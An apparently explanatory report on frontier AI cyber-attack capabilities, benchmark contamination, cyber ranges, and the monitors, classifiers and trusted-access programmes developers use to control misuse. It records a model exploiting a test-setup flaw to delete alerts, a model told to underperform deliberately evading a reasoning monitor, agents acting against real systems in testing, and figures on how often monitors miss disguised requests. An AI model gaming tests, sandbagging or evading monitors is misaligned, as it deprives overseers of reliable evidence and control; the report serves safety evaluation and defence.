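GPT‑6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data included a test's questions or answers. Tests built from known flaws are especially prone to contamination because once a flaw is public, people write about it, publish the patch and sometimes post a working exploit, all of which can end up in training data.

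In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to take over the program. Astra still received full credit. The skill was real, since an attacker could do the same to anyone running that old version. But the test was meant to measure whether Astra could work out an exploit for a flaw it had been shown.

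OpenAI then built a newer version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra took over the program much more often than GPT‑5.6 Sol and used far less text. OpenAI also reports that Astra found and used two zero-days during the test, which it could not have memorised from public reports. Even if the earlier perfect score did not mean much, Astra's improvement over Sol did not depend on old flaws.

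Other tests avoid contamination by using unpublished material. For SRE-Bench, the testers made 262 compiled programs from 19 privately written ones, and the models had to work out what each did without the source code. Given four attempts at each, Astra fully solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. OpenAI also gave both models 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses internally, and 21 of the challenges involved an undisclosed flaw. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one.

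Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos fixes for Firefox and the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the model's training data ended. Mythos crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 kernel flaws and built eight working exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. It built another eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

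These results affect how quickly updates need to be installed. A site owner who waits for monthly maintenance could be exposed for weeks to an exploit that a model built in an afternoon. Most cyberattacks use flaws that already have a patch, so the ability to build exploits for patched flaws may matter more to ordinary organisations than the discovery of zero-days.

Scores can also understate a model's ability. Mythos Preview kept solving new ExploitGym tasks when Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, whereas Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. GPT‑5.4 refused 36 of the tasks. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on, GPT‑5.5 built no exploits, so a test of the public version would have measured the filters rather than the model's ability.

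A model could also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and to hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following an instruction, so the result does not show that it held back in its cyber tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

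### How GPT‑5.3‑Codex came to be treated as High

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a multi-step attack. OpenAI's version had 15 scenarios by February 2026. In each, the model received a goal and had to plan a route, find weaknesses and link them together. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted it as a pass if the model succeeded at least once.

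The range was one of three tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model might be High. The company studied past incidents that had caused severe harm and found that the attackers had always needed advanced exploits, the ability to carry an attack through to its goal, and consistency. It tested for advanced exploits with capture-the-flag puzzles, for carrying an attack through with the range, and for consistency with CVE-Bench. A model had to pass all three, but OpenAI did not consider that enough to prove it was High.

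GPT‑5.3‑Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It only matched GPT‑5.2‑Codex on the puzzles, and on CVE-Bench it scored 90% against 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102. It improved most clearly on the range, where it passed 12 scenarios (80%) against GPT‑5.2‑Codex's 8 (53%). But the older GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max had passed 9, so the gain over OpenAI's best earlier result was three scenarios.

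Those three were difficult, and earlier models had succeeded in one of them only when the testers supplied key details. But the range had no security team, and the right route was easier to spot because the range lacked the clutter of a network that people have used for years.

Testing of GPT‑5.3‑Codex also showed how easily a flaw in the test can distort the result. In one scenario, a model that set off too many alerts was locked out for a while. GPT‑5.3‑Codex set off too many, then found a mistake in the test's setup, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model tried similar things and failed. OpenAI recorded the scenario as a failure, though a real intruder would also have used such a mistake.

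Tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, gave little sign of a large improvement from GPT‑5.2‑Codex to GPT‑5.3‑Codex. The newer model scored higher on simulated network attacks (86% against 68%), slightly lower on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% against 75%) and about the same on evading detection (53% against 52%). It solved none of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which require a model to manage an attack in several stages, stay within constraints and recover when something goes wrong.

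OpenAI labelled the model High as a precaution, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. That is a fair description of the published results. The label changed because OpenAI's tests could no longer show that the model was below that level, not because of a sudden change in what the model could do.

### The UK institute's networks

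AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. According to The Decoder, its network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network without any passwords and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and that it finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. A developer that tests an early version of a model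 may therefore underestimate the capability of the version it releases.

Digital Watch and OpenAI reported that GPT‑5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI reported 3 of 10 in a later post. With so few attempts, a difference of one means very little. GPT‑5.6 Sol finished in 7 of 10 attempts, according to OpenAI's system card. That result is harder to attribute to luck, because no model had finished even once before April.

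Sol did not finish a slightly different range called Doing Life, which has anti-virus software on every machine and older, less secure network features switched off. It reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. AISI considers the two ranges about equally difficult overall, so the extra protection may have helped, but it was not much of a barrier given how close Sol came to finishing.

### How quickly the skill is growing

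AISI also estimates how fast models are improving, using shorter tasks that each test a single skill. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Results for software tasks from the research organisation METR imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, which is consistent with the idea that coding and exploitation skills grow together.

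Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth, partly because its test had become too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In the ranges, models can use up to 100 million.

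The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The direction of the trend is therefore much more certain than the exact number of months, which applies to models up to early 2026.

### A network with no planted way in

By late 2026 The Last Ones had also become too easy for the strongest models, so AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders did not leave a weak path for the model to find, and they followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a company, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

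GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT‑6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, and its successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra, in all 12. The newer model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT‑6 Astra. GPT‑6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

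The models had to find routes that nobody had prepared, which answers one of the main objections to puzzles and the earlier ranges. They also tested ideas and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could break into a more secure network without human help.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy still does not include active defenders, and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The head start makes the measured speed and cost less reliable. The lack of defenders matters more, because a company that noticed an intruder in the first hour would have had at least four more hours to respond, even to the fastest run.

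Making the tests more realistic also makes them riskier, so running them safely means giving up some realism. AISI used to give agents internet access because real attackers have it, but in a few runs the agents acted against real systems. AISI paused its most dangerous tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

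AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and expects to test other developers' models later. The evidence here on Claude models after Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, their developer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit building, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its cyber tests and clearly beat Opus 5 on almost all of them, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The company's largest jump therefore came with Mythos Preview in April, although later gains would not show up on tests where a model already scored close to the maximum.

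### Real software, and the case for Critical

The most realistic tests use current software and flaws that nobody has found yet. OpenAI ran one to check whether GPT‑5.6 Sol had reached its Critical capability level. Sol searched for flaws in browsers and other widely used, hardened software for days at a time. It found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control of the program, but it never built a complete exploit. OpenAI rated Sol High rather than Critical, and attributed the lack of a complete exploit mainly to Sol's poor judgement about which leads to pursue further.

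In August 2026, OpenAI warned that its next model might be Critical. Its experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, with the source code for both and standard research tools. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents, which are agents working under the main one. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the work. By contrast, in December 2025 Andrew MacPherson had to guide an OpenAI model through his research on React.

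Astra took 29 hours to build a chain of exploits that got it through the browser and out of its sandbox. The experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release. That took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws and use one to gain rights it should not have had. That attack started from an account already on the machine, so an intruder would first need another way in.

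Irregular tested Astra on a larger set of targets with its FrontierCyber benchmark, which measures whether models can find and exploit zero-days in current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT‑5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra succeeded against targets including browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database system, where one flaw let anyone read and change data without logging in. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

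This last finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's verdict, because both routes to Critical require success against hardened systems. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI describes its operating system as hardened and its final browser target as the official release, while Irregular refers to targets that are "fully hardened". The test conditions also differed, as Irregular kept its tests off the public internet, whereas OpenAI's Astra had web access and a large team of subagents.

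OpenAI's own results are good evidence that Astra can exploit at least some hardened systems without expert guidance, but the definition requires "many", and OpenAI describes only two such targets in its expert-led tests. Irregular still concludes that offensive use of Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". The Zero Energy results, published three months after the verdict, strengthen the case on the other condition because the models worked out their own route through a better-defended network. AISI said these results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

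Irregular's results also allow a rough comparison over time. The last two columns in the table come from the same round of tests, but the first comes from February, and the challenges may have changed since then.

| Irregular's test | GPT‑5.3‑Codex | GPT‑5.6 Sol | GPT‑6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 85% | 100% |
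| Evading detection | 53% | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench challenges solved | None | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In seven months OpenAI's models went from solving none of the multi-stage scenarios to solving nearly all of them. Evasion was the only skill that did not improve, with the models still avoiding detection about half the time. This fits the idea that ordinary coding gives an agent no practice in staying unnoticed. A 52% success rate is still dangerous, because an attacker with many targets can tolerate being caught at some of them. But the security team at a single, closely monitored company has a chance to stop an intruder that reveals itself half the time.

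## How a developer monitors use on its own platform

OpenAI's rules require extra safeguards for any model it treats as High. The company therefore had to decide how to monitor the use of GPT‑5.3‑Codex and what to do when that use looked dangerous. It first limited where people could use the model.

### Why the API came later

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex only inside Codex, as it had done with GPT‑5.2‑Codex in December 2025. When it launched GPT‑5.2‑Codex, OpenAI said it was working towards "safely enabling" API access in the following weeks. Fortune (2026) called the controls on GPT‑5.3‑Codex "unusually tight".

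Access to GPT‑5.3‑Codex soon widened. On 9 February, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, began offering the model to paying users of its coding assistant, Copilot (GitHub, 2026). The API opened before the end of the month, and Microsoft began selling access through its Foundry platform, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry*. OpenAI caps API customers' use of the model according to their usage tier. It does not let them fine-tune the model, so they cannot train its refusals away.

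Because of the delay, most of the traffic for a few weeks came from people with OpenAI accounts using OpenAI's own harness. This let the company see how often its monitors flagged harmless work before other companies had built products on the model. It also needed the time to finish parts of the system. When OpenAI published its guide to the new safeguards, only a test version of Codex's command-line tool told users when their requests had gone to another model. The other versions were due to get the notice within days.

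The delay did much less to stop attackers, because anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription could use GPT‑5.3‑Codex from the first day. OpenAI still needed a way to recognise attackers among its subscribers.

### One request through the safeguards

Suppose a subscriber gives GPT‑5.3‑Codex the code of the photo site's caption reader and asks for a caption that takes over the server. Her request could be identical whether she owns the site and wants to know how serious the flaw is or plans to attack someone else's site that runs the same software.

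OpenAI sorts such requests with a risk taxonomy, which it uses both to train the model and to monitor it. The system card from OpenAI describes three main levels:

- **Low-risk dual use** covers legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker.
- **High-risk dual use** covers complex exploitation, searches for vulnerabilities by agents, scanning on a large scale, and the use of attack tools against hardened systems. It stops short of theft or damage.
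- **Harmful actions** include stealing passwords or data, running malware, and chaining exploits against other people's systems.

Explaining why the missing length check is dangerous would be low-risk. Writing a working exploit would probably be high-risk dual use, and sending it to someone else's server would be a harmful action.

The model's training is the first thing that could stop her. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.3‑Codex to refuse harmful actions, but its system card is inconsistent about high-risk dual use. One passage describes a model that completes dual-use requests, while another describes one that gives the most helpful answer it can without the high-risk details. It is therefore unclear from the card whether the model would give her the caption if nothing else intervened.

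Refusal training can also make models less useful to defenders. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that similar training made GPT‑5.2‑Codex slightly less helpful with high-risk dual-use requests, which include much professional security work.

Meanwhile, a monitoring system outside the model checks her prompts, the commands the agent proposes and the answers it writes. A fast classifier first labels whether the content relates to cybersecurity, so OpenAI doesn't have to run a slower, more expensive check on the many sessions in which people are building web pages or fixing spreadsheets.

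Content about cybersecurity goes on to a reasoning monitor, a language model that classifies it within the taxonomy. OpenAI compares this monitor to gpt-oss-safeguard, its published model for applying written safety policies. The company took the two-step design from its earlier system for catching requests for help with biological weapons.

If the monitor labels a programmer's request as high-risk, OpenAI may reroute it to GPT‑5.2, and she sees a notice naming the model that wrote the answer. She can report the decision if she thinks the monitor made a mistake. At launch the checks applied largely to whole accounts, so a programmer whose work looked suspicious could lose access to GPT‑5.3‑Codex until she joined the trusted access programme. OpenAI recognised that the programme would not suit everyone, so it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

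Rerouting reduces the risk only if GPT‑5.2 is much worse than GPT‑5.3‑Codex at attacking systems, and the evidence for that is mixed. On the 11 cyber-range scenarios for which OpenAI published both models' results, GPT‑5.3‑Codex passed 10 and GPT‑5.2 passed 7. But in Irregular's tests, GPT‑5.2 did better on simulated network attacks (100% against 86%) and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (80% against 72%). The two models tied on evading detection. Irregular ran them in different harnesses, which may account for some of the difference. Still, an attacker whom OpenAI rerouted in February might not have lost much capability.

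The monitor's labels also contribute to a record for her account. OpenAI gives accounts strikes, and experts review accounts that accumulate too many. Flagged Codex sessions go through further automated analysis, and a person reads some of the most worrying ones. The reviewers consider how much harm the work could do and what the user seems to intend. OpenAI can then warn her, restrict her access to the strongest cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban her.

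She could also reach this stage without doing anything wrong. Logged-in users could get high-risk dual-use help by default, but frequent users of that help had to verify their identity to keep access.

OpenAI tracks accounts because it thinks severe harm comes from whole campaigns, which last for weeks and involve many steps. It is hard to tell from a single request for an exploit whether the user is running such a campaign, and much easier to tell from thirty requests over a month that move from one company's login page to its payroll system.

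### What the sandbox is for

The sandbox around Codex limits what the agent can do, whatever the user intends. In the cloud version, the agent works in an isolated container on OpenAI's computers. On a user's own machine, it can normally edit only the files in the current project. Network access is off by default in both.

The sandbox mainly protects the user. For example, someone could hide instructions in a file to trick the agent into sending the user's passwords to a stranger. An agent without network access couldn't send them. The sandbox also limits the damage if the agent misunderstands an instruction and starts deleting things.

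The sandbox does little to stop a malicious user, because the user decides how much it restricts the agent, so OpenAI has to rely mainly on monitoring to prevent misuse. OpenAI first launched the cloud version of Codex with no network access, but users wanted the agent to download missing software. They can now choose which websites it may reach in each project, and on their own machines they can approve commands that run outside the sandbox. Irregular switched the sandbox off to test what GPT‑5.3‑Codex could do.

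### How accurate the monitor was

Two measures of a monitor's accuracy are recall, the share of dangerous items it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI measured both on deliberately difficult examples that security experts had labelled by hand. Some were jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were close to the line between low-risk and high-risk dual use.

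| What the reasoning monitor read | Recall | Precision | False alarms for each correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 1.7 |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% | 3.1 |

The last column is calculated from the precision. The monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous prompts and about a ninth of the dangerous answers. It caught a larger share when it read the answers, perhaps because a finished exploit is easier to recognise than a request for one, but it also raised more false alarms. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

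Ordinary traffic contains fewer disguised requests than this test, so the monitor's recall is probably higher there. Recall on the test is still useful for judging how the monitor would handle a careful attacker, who would also disguise requests.

The reasoning monitor checks only what the topic classifier passes on. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 90% of content about cybersecurity. If the classifier missed a tenth of the dangerous prompts and the reasoning monitor caught 77.8% of the rest, the system would catch about 70% overall. This estimate is pessimistic because a request for an exploit is usually easier to recognise as cybersecurity than, say, a question about network settings.

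An attacker rarely sends just one prompt, so the monitor usually has several chances to catch the attack. If it had an independent 78% chance of catching each prompt, it would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one of three dangerous prompts. The real chance is lower because wording that gets past the monitor once will often get past it again, and an attacker has good reason to reuse it.

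### Ten thousand flags

Even a monitor that misses few attackers can flag more sessions than its reviewers can check, because nearly all users are harmless. As an invented example, suppose people run a million coding sessions in a week, of which 100 are malicious. The monitor catches 78% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000 sessions.

| Invented example | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | All sessions |
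|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 78 | 9,999 | 10,077 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 989,901 | 989,923 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 78 of about 10,000 flags are correct, or one in 129. At ten minutes per flag, checking the week's flags would take 42 people working full-time. Precision is far lower here than in OpenAI's test because malicious sessions are rare, while the test contained many dangerous examples.

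Catching more attackers would hardly reduce the proportion of false alarms among the flags reviewers check. If the monitor caught all 100 malicious sessions but still flagged 1% of the harmless ones, one flag in 101 would be correct. If it still missed 22 of the 100 but flagged only 0.1% of harmless sessions, one flag in 14 would be correct. OpenAI lists the monitor's limited precision as a remaining risk because many false alarms can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

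Tracking flags by account can reduce the number of cases to review. Suppose the million sessions come from 50,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and five of these accounts belong to attackers. Reviewers look at an account only after three of its sessions are flagged. If false alarms are spread randomly among harmless users, about 50 harmless accounts will reach three flags, and all five attacker accounts almost certainly will too. Reviewers then have about 55 accounts to check instead of 10,077 sessions, and one in 11 of those accounts belongs to an attacker.

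But false alarms cluster on certain accounts. Every day, a security engineer who tests her company's software sends requests that look like an attacker's. In the worst case, all 9,999 false alarms would come from about 500 such engineers, and every one of those engineers would reach three flags. Of every 101 accounts that reached three flags, one would belong to an attacker and 100 to the defenders OpenAI most wants to help.

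The monitor's errors are probably closer to the worst case than to random. This makes the identity check more understandable, because it gives OpenAI a way to deal with people the monitor will keep flagging no matter how honest they are.

### Where Anthropic drew the line for Fable 5

Anthropic chose to block far more with Claude Fable 5. After the model became publicly available again in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should and should not block. The list divides requests into four categories, and some of its examples appear below.

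| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, avoiding detection, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised practice attacks), building exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
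| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Allow |

The owner of the photo site could ask Fable 5 to add the missing length check, but not to write a caption that takes over her own server. Anthropic accepts that penetration testers build exploits as part of their normal work, but it blocks these requests until it has better ways to limit access to known defenders. GPT‑5.3‑Codex had the opposite default, and logged-in users kept access to high-risk help unless their use of it attracted attention.

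Anthropic also blocks some requests that it would prefer to allow. It calls these the "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. This should catch more disguised attacks but also cause more false alarms. The list has no recall or precision figures for comparing the two companies' classifiers.

The companies also treat some tasks differently, so one may allow a security researcher's work that the other blocks. Anthropic counts analysing malware as benign, while OpenAI lists it among the uses that its trusted access programme supports. OpenAI's programme also supports research into how attackers avoid detection. Anthropic prohibits help with avoiding detection, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly use such techniques.

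Anthropic's hardest rule to apply is its limit on searching for vulnerabilities. It wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could find, since defenders benefit from fixing them, but not flaws that only Fable 5 or a top expert could find. A classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. The limit also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Once anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, Fable 5 should be allowed to find it too under Anthropic's reasoning.

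### What changed with GPT‑6 Astra

OpenAI had moved much closer to Anthropic's position by the time it released GPT‑6 Astra in September 2026. It blocks users outside its trusted access programme from running large-scale searches for vulnerabilities with agents and from developing chained exploits. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed only 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, and 7.4% of tasks that involved simulating an attack. Approved defenders can get much more help, but the ordinary subscriber with the caption reader would almost certainly not get her exploit.

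OpenAI also began its refusal training with more realistic material. It built practice tasks for agents from real cybersecurity traffic to teach the model to act safely over many steps as well as answer safely.

OpenAI trained Astra to follow stricter limits for accounts that look risky, refusing most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer. The monitors also use more context for these accounts. Users of GPT‑5.3‑Codex who looked suspicious could end up with an older model for all their work, whereas such users can keep Astra's help with ordinary programming and lose mainly its help with security.

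Astra's safeguards also include classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. OpenAI first used these classifiers with GPT‑5.6 Sol. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer before the user sees the rest. A separate check then examines the content, and the system blocks it if it is harmful or lets the answer continue if it is not.

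After a false alarm, a harmless user may notice only a short pause, so OpenAI can let the first warning trigger more easily than it could if every warning led to a refusal. But activations differ between models, so the company has to train new classifiers for each one. It uses this pause only in higher-risk cases.

Every conversation still goes through a topic check and a reasoning monitor. The topic check now uses both classifiers that read activations and an updated version of the older classifiers, and it passes on anything that any of them flags. According to OpenAI, the reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one it used with GPT‑5.5. The clearest changes are therefore to the parts around the monitor and to how much OpenAI blocks.

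### Watching the model as well as the user

All these safeguards are designed for danger that comes from the user. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor for danger from the model itself, such as an agent transferring private data without permission or deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that running the monitor takes a significant amount of computing power. The monitor resembles the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own employees' agents.

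This misalignment monitor reads the model's written reasoning alongside its actions and the conversation. It runs while the agent works instead of approving each step in advance, so the agent can do some damage before the monitor reacts. If the monitor detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. Users of ChatGPT and Codex can sometimes review what the agent did and let it continue. Some conversations cannot resume, including those the monitor stops in the API.

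The monitor covers some uses of the API less fully than others. When a customer's requests carry no lasting link to earlier ones, the monitor can check each request and send the customer an alert, but OpenAI cannot join the requests into one history or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI does not monitor Astra for misalignment at all in an older interface called Chat Completions. This gap matters less because Astra can call tools only through the newer interface, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

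The monitor also relies partly on reasoning text that the model can shape. In one test, OpenAI told its models to write their reasoning in unusual ways, such as alternating between capital and small letters. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT‑5.6 Sol 16.1%. This doesn't show that Astra hides its plans, and OpenAI found it better behaved than Sol overall. But reasoning text is less reliable evidence when the model has more control over it, so the record of the model's actions becomes more important.

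Before the release, OpenAI warned users that the new monitoring checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It did not apply these checks to the cheaper GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna, which it rated High instead of Critical. It gave those two the safeguards it had built for the GPT‑5.6 models.

### What the platform's owner can't easily see

A user can divide a harmful project into pieces that each look harmless. OpenAI calls this "mosaic decomposition", and in February it described the risk as under-studied. A monitor that judges one message at a time has nothing to flag if each message is low-risk by itself. Reviewing an account's history helps only if all the pieces come from that account. By September, OpenAI was planning for users who spread a project over several sessions, accounts, products and tools.

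Catching such a project requires keeping more data and comparing it over a longer period, which is why Anthropic argued against zero data retention. OpenAI kept its zero-retention commitments when it introduced the misalignment monitor, so it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

OpenAI acknowledges that a banned user could return under a new identity, and that the outside company that verifies identities could make mistakes. An attacker could also take over a trusted user's account. Monitoring would then show what looks like a security professional with a good record doing her usual work.

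Monitoring is also harder when a customer serves many users of its own. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on GPT‑5.3‑Codex, and one of its 10,000 users is preparing an attack. If all the requests reach OpenAI under the company's account, OpenAI can either tolerate the attacker or cut off the other 9,999 users as well. To avoid this, OpenAI lets customers attach a safety identifier to each request, which separates each user's traffic and lets OpenAI act against the attacker alone. But OpenAI's system cards describe the identifier as optional.

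Even a monitor with access to every request would lack some of the information it needed. Experts who apply the same taxonomy sometimes disagree about borderline cases, so more data would not always settle them. OpenAI's rules also forbid security testing without the system owner's permission, which is usually given outside the conversation. A monitor could not rely on a statement like "the server is mine" to distinguish the woman with the caption reader, who could write it truthfully, from an attacker who was lying.

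## Who is given the strongest cyber capabilities

Developers often can't tell from a request whether it comes from a system's owner or an attacker, so they vet some users in advance and, for those they approve, answer requests they would block from anyone else. OpenAI calls this trusted access, and Anthropic and Google run similar programmes under other names.

A developer that approves the wrong account may give an attacker answers for months, whereas a monitor that misjudges one request gives away a single answer. The access programmes therefore have rules about account security, permitted work and who else may use the model.

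### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber program on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT‑5.3‑Codex. Individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processed, according to Willison (2026). Researchers who wanted a model with fewer restrictions could ask to join a smaller, invitation-only group.

In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers for users willing to provide more proof of the work they do. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to look for flaws in compiled programs, a task Anthropic blocks for ordinary users of Opus 5.

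The programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August, when OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced them. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for building exploits and running authorised practice attacks, and it includes models that OpenAI trained for security work.

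Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid ChatGPT plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. Before they can verify their identity, they must switch on a setting that replaces their password with more secure ways of signing in, and register at least one physical security key, a small device used to sign in. OpenAI also considers the risk, the applicant's intended use and whether the applicant could help to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. If it rejects an application, its support staff cannot overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

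OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a separate route for companies. A company first verifies through Persona that it is a real business, and OpenAI then checks whether it is eligible and suitable. After approval, the company's administrators choose which employees and internal projects get access. Red requires separate approval, and staff must sign in through the company's own login system. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI has given a few of them access as exceptions.

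The identity check shows who the site's owner is, but not whether she owns the server she wants to attack. OpenAI's terms require her to have permission from the owner of every system she tests, but its published application steps don't require her to prove that permission for each target. The check works mainly by making her accountable. If she breaks the rules, OpenAI knows whom to ban, and she would need a new identity, not just a new email address, to come back.

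The physical key is meant to stop someone from taking over a trusted account. A thief can't get in by tricking the owner into revealing a password, because the account no longer accepts passwords. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to register a key. A member who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose the account.

### What approval changes

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access using React2Shell, the flaw Andrew MacPherson studied in December. When an ordinary user asked for a demonstration exploit, OpenAI's safeguards either blocked the request or led GPT‑5.5 to offer a safer alternative, such as a tool for finding outdated versions. For an approved user, the same model wrote the exploit and ran it against a vulnerable server on the user's own machine.

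The user then asked for a test against a live website. GPT‑5.5 declined, even with trusted access, and suggested checks that didn't involve an exploit. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built the tool for the live test and tried it on a practice server. The request contained no evidence that the user owned the website or had permission to attack it. OpenAI was relying instead on what it already knew about the account.

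Blue mainly loosens the classifiers and monitoring systems outside the model. OpenAI wrote in August that Blue removes the system-level guardrails, but under its current terms most existing safeguards still apply. Red also gives access to models OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the difference by counting how often each model completed requests for advanced work, including exploit chains and login bypasses.

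| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures measure whether a model complied with requests, not whether its exploits worked. Blue made almost no difference because Sol's training led it to refuse nearly all of these requests, regardless of the classifiers. The test covers the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps people who analyse malware or review code. Before GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, even the specialised model refused more than four in ten requests, and security researchers had complained about the refusals.

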